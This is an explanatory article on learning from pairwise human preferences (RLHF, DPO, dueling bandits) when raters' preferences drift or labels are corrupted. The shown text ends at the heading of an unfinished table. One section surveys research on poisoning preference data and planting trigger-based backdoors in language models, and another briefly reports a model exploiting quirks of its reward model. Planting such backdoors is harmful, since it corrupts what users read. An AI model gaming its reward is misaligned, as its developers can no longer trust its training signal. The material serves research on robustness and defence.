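# Learning from pairwise human preferences when raters change their minds or are corrupted

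## How does a model keep learning from pairwise human judgements?

Learning from pairwise preferences trains AI models on human comparisons. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user of a product, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones raters pick. Developers rely on comparisons because helpfulness or tact is hard to define in a rule, and because people compare two things more consistently than they score one thing on a scale.

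Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model of paired comparisons behind the method in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined it with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and chose the clip with the better behaviour. On the robot tasks, 700 such choices brought the system close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. Language-model developers adopted the approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They rarely train only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems keep updating the preference data and the models they train on it, and Meta has repeatedly retrained a deployed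 chatbot. A model that keeps learning this way also keeps learning from errors in its labels, which can arise because raters change their minds and some have reasons to lie.

### From a choice on a screen to a reward

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model about any task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one to continue with. The interface also recorded how strong the preference was. The team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so each training example consisted of a prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply.

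To turn wins and losses into a scale of quality, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Under this model, the 27% of choices that go to B are ordinary variation, not mistakes. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

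Nobody observes the rewards, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It typically starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small across the whole dataset:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

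If the reward model already scores A one point higher than B in the pair above, a label in favour of A gives a loss of 0.31 and pushes the two scores slightly further apart. A label in favour of B gives a loss of 1.31 and pulls the scores together about 2.7 times as strongly. This stronger correction helps when the reward model is wrong, but when the model already has the order right, it makes a false label affect the scores more than a true one.

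The formula fits some real data well. When Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices, the reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. But plain Bradley-Terry implies that raters almost never err once the gap is large. Christiano's team corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the choice.

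### From a reward to a changed model

The reward model can now score responses that no human has compared. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far π's response probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

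The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that raters compared. To test what happens with less similar responses, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised the language model against the first reward model and scored the results with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores fell below the first's, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks of the reward model it trained against. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the same failure over repeated rounds of training.

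The model that exactly maximises the objective multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e raised to the power (reward gap)/β. With a reward gap of 1, the odds are multiplied by 2.7 if β = 1 and by about 22,000 if β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns a modest error in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. Anthropic's team set its penalty weight to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty had little effect during most of training.

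Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the relation just described between rewards and the best model, and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In this equation *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, and Z(x) is a normalising sum over every possible response, far too large to compute. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. When the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model's own probabilities for the winner *w* and the loser *l*:

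$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. A response's reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since the start of training. Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the update is strongest where the model's current ranking of the pair contradicts the label. A false label therefore still has extra influence, as it did when training a reward model.

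DPO's equivalence with RLHF also requires a model flexible enough to represent the ideal answer. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a counterexample with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. When the dataset held ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response a probability of 48%. When it held fifty comparisons of the first and third responses and only five of each other pair, the best response fell to 21% and became the least likely of the three. The true rewards were the same in both cases, and only the number of times raters compared each pair had changed.

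### Fixed datasets and learning in rounds

In offline training, someone collects the comparisons in advance and the dataset never changes. DPO in its original form works this way. In online learning, the data arrive in rounds. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, raters choose between them, and the model is trained on their choices before it writes the next batch. Training in practice often falls between the two. Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks, gave the new versions to their crowdworkers, and mixed the new comparisons with the old.

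Fresh comparisons help because a model starts producing outputs during training that the old comparisons do not cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the game. Some of the resulting Pong players avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Anthropic's team trained language models on two datasets of equal size, using identical settings. One dataset contained only comparisons from the initial model, and the other was an even mixture that included data from later, improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

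Google DeepMind researchers reported a similar advantage in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data alone could explain it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that each sufficiently large batch updates the model so that the next batch is more informative. In their setting, online DPO needs only some additional rounds to cut its error tenfold, while a learner restricted to pairs from the starting model needs, in the worst case, about a hundred times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that every label comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one fixed reward function.

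The loop that speeds up learning can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a model has two candidate responses to a prompt, and A is truly better than B. If it produces each half the time, half of the sampled pairs compare A with B. If unlucky or false labels in the first round push A down to 1%, only about 2% of pairs in the next round compare the two. Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 20 could then correct the error, instead of 500. A false label distorts the fit in a fixed dataset too, but in online learning it also changes which pairs raters compare later.

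*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves an extreme version of this. If the starting model gives the best response a very small probability, online DPO may need exponentially many rounds before it tries that response. This is consistent with the result of Kim and colleagues, whose fast convergence requires batches large enough to make up for poor initial coverage. One remedy is to explore deliberately, as in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which adds a bonus for kinds of response that past comparisons have rarely covered. Anthropic took a cruder approach and deployed several versions of the model at once, because RLHF tends to make any single version less varied.

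### The dueling bandit

Theorists study a simplified version of this loop called the dueling bandit. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In the basic bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines and has to find out which pays best by playing them. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options in each round and observes only which one wins. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, gives the example of a search engine newly installed at a company. The engine has several ways of ranking documents. It can mix the results of two of them on one page, and the users' clicks indicate which they prefer.

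A preference matrix gives the probability, for every pair of options, that the first beats the second. The learner does not know these probabilities and estimates them from wins and losses. The number of comparisons needed to tell two options apart grows with the inverse square of the winner's margin over 50%, so an option that wins 51% of its duels takes roughly 500 times as many comparisons to identify as one that wins 73%. While the learner gathers these comparisons, users are given some of the weaker options. Regret measures the resulting loss as the total shortfall of the learner's choices against a stated benchmark.

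Choosing the benchmark requires a definition of "best". A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. A Borda winner is the option with the highest average chance of beating the others. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) show in *Sparse Dueling Bandits* that these can be different options. With ten options, for example, option C might beat each of the others 51% of the time, while option B beats C 49% of the time and always beats the rest. C is then the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average is 94% and C's is 51%. A company choosing a T-shirt design would surely want B.

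A Borda winner always exists, but a Condorcet winner may not, because preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in a large set of real web-search data. Recent theory, such as *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), treats the two as separate objectives. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward is both the Borda and the Condorcet winner, so there is no need to choose between them.

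Theorists make the dueling bandit more like a chatbot by adding a context, which represents the prompt, and letting the best option depend on it. In the contextual dueling bandit of *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024), the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and the learner has to find the weights. Real language models are more complicated, but this setup keeps the essential loop of offering two responses, receiving a judgement and updating.

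### Three assumptions

The standard methods assume that preferences are fixed. In the original dueling bandit, the chance that one option beats another is the same in every round. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, call this assumption "likely to be violated" in many applications, and give the example of tastes in films that shift with the season. RLHF and DPO make the same assumption, as Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, so a real change of mind looks like noise in the labels. If A leads B by one point for the first half of a dataset and trails by one point for the second, the pooled data are evenly split and the fitted gap is zero, although the true gap was never zero.

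The methods also assume that labels are honest. Bradley-Terry allows for plenty of disagreement, and Christiano's 10% allowance covers careless slips, but both treat "wrong" labels as random, whereas an adversary can choose which labels to corrupt. In the setting that Di and colleagues analyse, the adversary knows which two responses the learner has selected and which one truly won, and then decides whether to flip the label, up to a total of *C* flips. Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss distinguishes such a flip from an honest minority opinion.

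Finally, a single reward function is supposed to describe all raters. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their own researchers and their crowdworkers on which response was better. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, but people can also want different things, and pooling their votes may then leave no consistent ranking. For example, if one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit to an equal number of votes on each pair gives all three responses the same reward, even though none of the raters is indifferent between them.

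## How is robustness to drift and corruption measured?

Theorists use regret to measure how well a learner copes with drifting preferences or false labels. Researchers who train language models instead count how often the finished model ranks or writes responses as it should. Most of these measures require information that operators of real systems lack.

### Fixed and moving benchmarks

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, defined regret for dueling bandits whose preferences change. In round *t* the learner picks options *a* and *b*, and P_t(i, a) is the chance that option *i* would beat *a* in that round. Measured against a benchmark option *i*, the round costs the learner

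$$r_t(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_t(i,a) + P_t(i,b) - 1\right]$$

The regret in a round is 0 if both picks are the benchmark, and ½ if both would certainly lose to it. Static regret is the total over all T rounds when the benchmark is the single option that makes that total largest, which is the best fixed choice in hindsight. Dynamic regret is the total when the benchmark is the best option in each round.

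Kleine Buening and Saha use a two-option example to show how much static and dynamic regret can differ. Suppose option 1 always wins for the first 500 rounds and option 2 always wins for the next 500. A learner that picks option 1 throughout has a static regret of 0 because no fixed choice does better; option 2 would have lost as much in the first half as it gained in the second. The learner's dynamic regret is 250, because it does not switch to option 2 and so loses ½ in each of the last 500 rounds. In general, if the winner changes halfway through T rounds, this learner's dynamic regret is T/4.

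Dynamic regret can also be too strict. If a new coin toss decided the better option in each round, any learner would have an expected dynamic regret of 250 over 1,000 rounds. Theorists therefore prove bounds on dynamic regret only when the amount of change is limited.

Regret figures from different papers may be in different units. Di and colleagues add up gaps in reward, while Saha and Gupta use gaps in win probability. If both chosen responses fall one reward point short of the best one, the round adds 2 to regret on Di's scale and about 0.23 on Saha and Gupta's. Son and colleagues study a model that is trained once on old data and then deployed. They measure the gap in expected reward between the best model and the trained one, using only the preferences at present.

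### How much change, and how many false labels

Saha and Gupta limit change in two ways. The number of switches, S, counts the rounds in which any win probability differs from the round before. The total variation, V_T, adds up the size of the changes, taking the largest change for any pair in each round:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{a,b} \left|P_t(a,b) - P_{t-1}(a,b)\right|$$

In the two-option example, S and V_T are both 1. If option 1's chance of winning fell evenly from 60% to 40% over 1,000 rounds, S would be 999 and V_T only 0.2. So S suits abrupt changes and V_T suits gradual ones.

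S and V_T can both greatly overstate the difficulty of learning. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options, in which option 1 always has a 55% chance of beating each of the others. Options 2 and 3 alternate every round, with one certain to beat the other. Over 1,000 rounds, S and V_T both reach 999, yet a learner that has found option 1 never needs to change its choice. They prefer to count changes of the Condorcet winner, or to add up the changes in that winner's chances of beating the other options. Both of these measures are 0 in the example.

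The corruption budget C limits how much an adversary can change the feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced it for ordinary bandits as the total amount by which the adversary changes the numerical rewards. Di and colleagues' count of flipped labels is equivalent for pairwise preferences, because each flip changes a label by exactly 1.

However, one adversary can be more dangerous than another with the same budget. In the 2018 setting, the adversary acts before learning which option the learner picked, so it can waste its budget on options the learner ignores. Di and colleagues' adversary acts after the choice and avoids that waste. C also doesn't reflect where the flips fall, so 50 flips scattered over unrelated prompts count the same as 50 aimed at one prompt.

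Regret can be computed from the true rewards or the corrupted ones. Di and colleagues use the true rewards, which reflect what users experience. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the two versions differ by at most 2C for ordinary bandits, so the choice matters little when C is small.

Experimenters measure robustness in simulations, where they can set the true preferences themselves. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) sets C, the number of false labels, to 10, 15 and 20 in a simulated problem and plots the cumulative regret. The plots are exact because the researchers also chose the rewards. They couldn't make such plots for a deployed chatbot because they wouldn't know the true preferences.

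### Testing a model trained on tampered data

With language models, researchers usually tamper with a dataset, train on it and test the resulting model. The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker added or altered. The simplest test measures how often the model ranks the better response higher on untouched test pairs. *TPO* (2026) uses this test after reversing between 10% and 40% of the training labels, either at random or by a rule based on the preference margin.

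Researchers also test what the model writes. Many attacks plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The attack success rate is the share of test cases where the model behaves as the attacker intended. Researchers usually report it alongside the model's performance on clean tasks, because an attack that ruins the model is easy to notice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also report near-trigger accuracy in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. This is the share of cases where the model behaves normally when the prompt contains something that only resembles the trigger.

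Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) combined such measures in *PoisonBench*, a benchmark for poisoned preference data first released in 2024. They used DPO to train 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In four scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and rewrote the preferred response in 3% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to include that term. In the other four, the attacker wanted less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient answers, and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of UltraFeedback, another public dataset.

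For the mentions, the benchmark scores attack success and stealth as

$$\text{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \left|f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

where *f* is the frequency of the name in the model's responses, and "clean" refers to a twin model trained in the same way on untouched data. Subtracting the twin's frequency keeps the attacker from getting credit for names the model would have mentioned anyway. For the other four scenarios, average scores from a reward model replace the frequencies.

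Average attack success for the mentions varied widely across models, from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, attack success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. Swapped labels cut the helpfulness score by 21 to 58 points but cut the honesty score by no more than 12.

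Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning ratio from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly linearly with the ratio. They conclude that even minimal poisoning can change a model substantially, but their fit for Llama-3-8b and Tesla implies that 1% poison puts the name in only about one response in 400. Each further percentage point multiplies that frequency by about four.

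The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Attack success for Tesla on Llama-3-8b was 5.6 points with the benchmark's standard trigger and 96.6 with another. Qwen-1.5-14b was usually more vulnerable than Llama-3-8b, but two of the eight triggers reversed the order. A low score on PoisonBench therefore shows resistance to one attack but is weak evidence of resistance to others.

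These results are outdated, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer benchmarks cover other stages of training. For example, *PoisonForge* (2026) tests targeted poisoning of instruction-tuned models, which learn from example answers instead of preferences.

### Stealth and clean performance

A model can get a high stealth score because the poison barely affected it. Yi-1.5-9b averaged 99.4% for this reason, so Fu and colleagues multiply stealth by attack success to get an overall score. The stealth score also covers only the targeted behaviour in prompts without the trigger. They separately compared triggered responses with the preferred responses in the original dataset. The clean Qwen-1.5-14b won 58% of these comparisons on helpfulness, but the model won only 26% after the Trump attack, although its stealth score for that attack was 99.45%.

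Stealth can also mean that the poisoned data looks normal. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned the training data of models that read both images and text by changing the images too slightly for people to see. Every label remained correct, so a reviewer who checked the preferences would have found nothing wrong. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned.

Good performance on clean tasks also doesn't show that the data are clean. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets designed to raise a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use them. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100%. The datasets contained ordinary fine-tuning data rather than preference pairs, but the weakness is in the benchmark check,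 which developers also apply to preference-trained models.

### What a percentage leaves out

A poisoning ratio omits the number of poisoned examples, which may matter more than the ratio. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. They found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning.

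*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies users who corrupt feedback data by upvoting false answers. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% before any poisoning. The attack therefore accounts for at most 39 percentage points.

An attack can appear to work or fail depending on how the question is asked. Hillel and colleagues poisoned 10% of 2,000 examples with claims about fictional entities. Given two statements to choose from, the model picked the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Asked an open question, it gave its original answer, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. False content appeared only when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, in 16% of open answers. There was no such gap for insecure code, which the model chose in 53%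 of multiple-choice questions and wrote in 60% of open-ended tasks. A multiple-choice result is therefore a poor guide to what users will read, and can overstate or understate the attack's effect.

A person, or more often another model, must also decide which open-ended answers count as successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic evaluators the same responses from two models under attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators ranked the models in opposite order, while human labels showed little difference between them. The attacks used hostile prompts rather than poisoned data, but poisoning studies rely on similar evaluators.

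Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add that comparisons must use the same number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. An evaluator can also distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the evaluator is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because it overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

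### Simulated drift

Tests of drift need preferences that change at a known time, which real datasets rarely contain, so Son and colleagues made their own datasets. They gave each training example a random time step from 1 to 100, then labelled the early examples with one reward model and the later ones with another. In other tests, they replaced a reward for helpfulness with one for safety, either at once or gradually. They also took survey answers on global issues and gradually blended American opinions into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones.

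One measure of robustness to drift is reward accuracy on current preferences, the share of held-out pairs, labelled according to the latest preferences, that the trained model ranks correctly. In the hardest case, the preferences switch at step 81 from one reward model to another that disagrees with it on every pair, so about 80% of the training labels are out of date. A model that learned the old preferences perfectly would then score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%.

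This design gives full control over the timing and strength of the drift, but the drift is artificial. In the tests that switch between reward models, the two models disagree on the labels of at least half of the training pairs, and nothing else about the data changes over time. Differences between American and German respondents also don't show how either group changes its mind. Such tests can show that a method follows a given pattern of change, but not whether people's preferences change that way.

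### What an operator can compute

| Measure | What it requires | On a running system |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret | The true best option in every round | No |
| Static regret | True win probabilities | An estimate, over a stretch of rounds |
| S and V_T | True win probabilities in every round | No, though asking raters the same question again gives a rough idea |
| C and poisoning ratio | Knowledge of which data are false | No |
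| Attack success rate | The attacker's trigger and aim | Only for attacks the operator already suspects |
| PoisonBench's stealth score | A twin model trained on clean data | Only with a dataset the operator trusts |
| Clean-task performance | A test with known answers | Yes |
| Reward accuracy on current preferences | Fresh labels | Yes, as agreement with those labels |

Agreement with fresh labels has a ceiling below 100% because raters vary. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, even a perfect model would match only 73% of the labels. A drop in agreement can come from drift, careless raters or an attack, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

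ANACONDA, an algorithm by Kleine Buening and Saha, estimates static regret by comparing randomly chosen pairs of the remaining options. It uses the results to estimate how far each option trails its strongest fixed rival over a stretch of rounds. With ten options remaining, a given ordered pair comes up about once in 100 rounds, so the algorithm counts each win 100 times to make up for the rounds in which that pair isn't compared. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it requires users to judge random pairs. It also assumes honest labels, so an adversary who flips them changes the measured regret as well as the model.

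## How can a learner keep up with preferences that change?

A learner can follow changing preferences only by giving up some of its old evidence. If it does this too slowly, it keeps offering responses that people no longer prefer, but if it does so too quickly, it relies on a few noisy labels. The right speed depends on how much preferences change, which is rarely known in advance.

### Two players and a minimum weight

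Saha and Gupta start from EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that makes no assumption about how rewards change. Their first algorithm, DEX3.P, runs two copies of EXP3 as opposing players. Each round has four steps:

1. Each player picks an option. It keeps a weight for every option and picks in proportion to the weights, apart from a small share of purely random picks.
2. A rater compares the two options. The player whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.
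3. Each player divides its reward by the probability of the pick it made, so a win counts 20 times if the player picks that option only 5% of the time. This makes up for the rounds in which the player did not try it.
4. Each player multiplies the option's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with this score.

Each player earns most by picking options that beat the other's picks, so both tend to move towards the best option. The static regret of DEX3.P grows roughly as √(KT), where K is the number of options and T the number of rounds.

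However, an option's weight is a product over all past rounds, so an option that has lost for a long time has a tiny weight and would need a long run of wins to recover. DEX3.S, the version for changing preferences, adds a small fraction of the player's total weight (about 2.7/T) to every option after each round. This limits how far a losing option can fall behind, so it can recover much sooner once raters start to prefer it.

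If the learner knows the number of switches S or the total variation V_T, DEX3.S has a dynamic regret of about

$$\sqrt{SKT} \qquad \text{or} \qquad V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

Both rates come from dividing the T rounds into stretches. If preferences are stable within each of S equal stretches, the learner loses about √(KT/S) in each, which adds up to √(SKT). Under gradual drift, preferences change within every stretch. Shorter stretches add loss because the learner has to relearn more often, while longer ones give the best option more time to change. The rate in V_T comes from the stretch length that balances these two losses.

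With ten options and a million rounds, the first expression gives 10,000 for ten switches, and the second gives about 21,500 for a total variation of 1. The most a learner could lose is 500,000. Both figures omit constants and a logarithmic factor, which is about 19 for a bound that holds with 90% probability, so they show how regret grows and are not forecasts. Saha and Gupta also prove that for any algorithm, some preference sequences cause regret of this order, so no algorithm can guarantee much better rates.

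A learner that doesn't know S has to use a generic step size, which raises the bound to S√(KT), or about 31,600 in the example. In simulations with ten options, DEX3.S did only slightly better over long runs than DEX3.P and an older algorithm, REX3, neither of which has a guarantee for dynamic regret.

### When nobody knows how much will change

Kleine Buening and Saha designed ANACONDA for a learner that knows neither S nor V_T. It starts by considering every option, and drops an option once the estimate described earlier shows that the option has trailed another by too much. But a dropped option may later become the best one, and a learner that never plays it will not detect the change.

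ANACONDA therefore schedules replays, which bring back all the options for a limited time. It draws their timing and length at random. A replay of *m* rounds begins in any given round with probability 1/√(*ms*), where *s* is the number of rounds since the last restart. After 10,000 rounds, the probability is 1 in 800 for a replay of 64 rounds and 1 in 6,400 for one of 4,096 rounds. Short replays spend few rounds on dropped options and catch large changes early, while long ones can detect small changes. If a replay shows that one of the remaining options has fallen behind, the algorithm drops it too. When none remain, it restarts from scratch.

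ANACONDA's regret grows roughly as K√(S_CW·T), where S_CW is the number of times the Condorcet winner changes. This rate is the best possible in T and S_CW up to logarithmic factors, but the factor of K might be reducible to √K. If all ten switches in the example change the winner, the expression equals 31,600, the same as DEX3.S achieves without knowing S. ANACONDA has the advantage when the winner changes more times than there are options. Its bound also includes a factor of log³ T, about 2,600 for a million rounds, so it is useful mainly for very long runs. The bound also requires a Condorcet winner in every round.

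### Which shifts can a learner track?

A learner loses little by ignoring a new winner that leads for only a few rounds or by a tiny margin. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore count a shift as significant only when each of the *K* options has built up regret of at least √(*Kn*) over some stretch of *n* rounds since the previous significant shift. Until then, at least one option is safe to keep playing.

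Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether a learner can achieve regret of about √(KLT) without knowing L, the number of significant shifts. The answer depends on two conditions, both of which require a ranking of the options in every round. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so their margins over an even chance are 10 and 20 points. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's margin over C to be at least the larger of these, so A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The stochastic triangle inequality limits A's margin over C to their sum, so A can beat C at most 80% of the time.

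Having a Condorcet winner in every round does not guarantee that a learner can keep up. In Suk and Agarwal's counterexample, a coin toss decides in each round whether option 1 always beats option 3 or always loses to it. Option 2 is almost evenly matched with both. A learner that always played option 2 would lose almost nothing, so there are no significant shifts. But over many coin tosses, every option wins half its duels against every other, so the labels don't show which option is safe. For any learner, some arrangement of the options causes an average loss of at least T/8 over T rounds, or 125,000 over a million rounds.

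This counterexample breaks the triangle inequality because option 1's margin over option 3 is far larger than the tiny margins of option 1 over option 2 and option 2 over option 3 combined. A similar counterexample satisfies the triangle inequality but breaks strong transitivity. When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves a rate of √(KLT) up to logarithmic factors, while ANACONDA achieves K√(LT). With fixed preferences, the best possible rate is √(KT) whether or not the two conditions hold, so they are necessary only when preferences change.

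Bradley-Terry meets both conditions. If option A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often. A beats C 88% of the time, which is between the required minimum of 73% and maximum of 96%. But a group of raters with different rewards may not meet the conditions, even if each rater does. The three raters with circular rankings described earlier do not even produce a Condorcet winner.

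### A reward that depends on time

These algorithms learn about each option separately, which is why their regret grows with K. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so it has to apply what it learns from one response to others. Son and colleagues adapted DPO to drift by using the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had already applied to sports tournaments. It makes the reward depend on time:

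$$P(A \succ B \text{ at time } t) = \sigma\big(r(A,t) - r(B,t)\big)$$

The developer wants the reward at the present time T, but most labels reflect earlier rewards. If change is limited, a recent label says more about the present than an old one. Son and colleagues therefore fit the present reward to all the labels, but multiply each label's loss by γ raised to the power of its age. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the newest labels have age 0:

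$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,\text{age}_i} \log \sigma\big(r(w_i,T) - r(l_i,T)\big)$$

The rest of the derivation follows DPO. Writing the present reward in terms of the model's own probabilities again makes the normalising sum cancel, which gives the loss for non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO):

$$L_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,\text{age}_i} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_i \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l_i \mid x_i)}\right)$$

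NS-DPO adds one factor to the DPO loss and requires recording when each label was given. As γ approaches 1, it becomes ordinary DPO.

γ determines how quickly old labels lose weight. With γ = 0.95, the weights of all past steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the method effectively uses about 20 steps' worth of labels. A label loses half its weight in about 14 steps and keeps about 8% of it after 50 steps.

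Suppose A leads B by one point for 50 steps and then trails by one point for 50 steps. An unweighted fit gives a gap of zero. With γ = 0.95, the older half of the labels has only 7% of the total weight, and the fitted gap is −0.84, close to the current true gap of −1. But if preferences reverse completely after a long stable period, the old labels still outweigh the new ones for the first 13 steps.

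### What the guarantee requires

Son and colleagues prove that the trained model's shortfall in expected present reward is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$d \, \sqrt{B_T} \; n^{-1/4}$$

where *n* is the number of labels, *d* the number of features that determine the reward, and B_T a limit on the total distance that the best model's parameters move over time. For a given B_T, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard offline methods with a fixed reward need only four times as many.

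The proof assumes that the model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas a language model's features usually change during training. It also assumes that the features and weights are bounded, that the starting model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space, and that each time step contributes a similar number of labels. The proof sets γ to 1 − √(B_T/(*d*T)), so the developer must know B_T.

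The guarantee also depends on drift slowing down. Since each step adds a similar number of labels, *n* grows in proportion to T. If preferences keep moving at a constant speed, B_T does too, and the bound gets worse as labels accumulate. The bound improves only if B_T grows more slowly than the square root of T.

### How well does discounting work on language models?

Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, on their drifting datasets. The table compares its reward accuracy on current preferences.

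| Training data | Simulated drift | NS-DPO compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|
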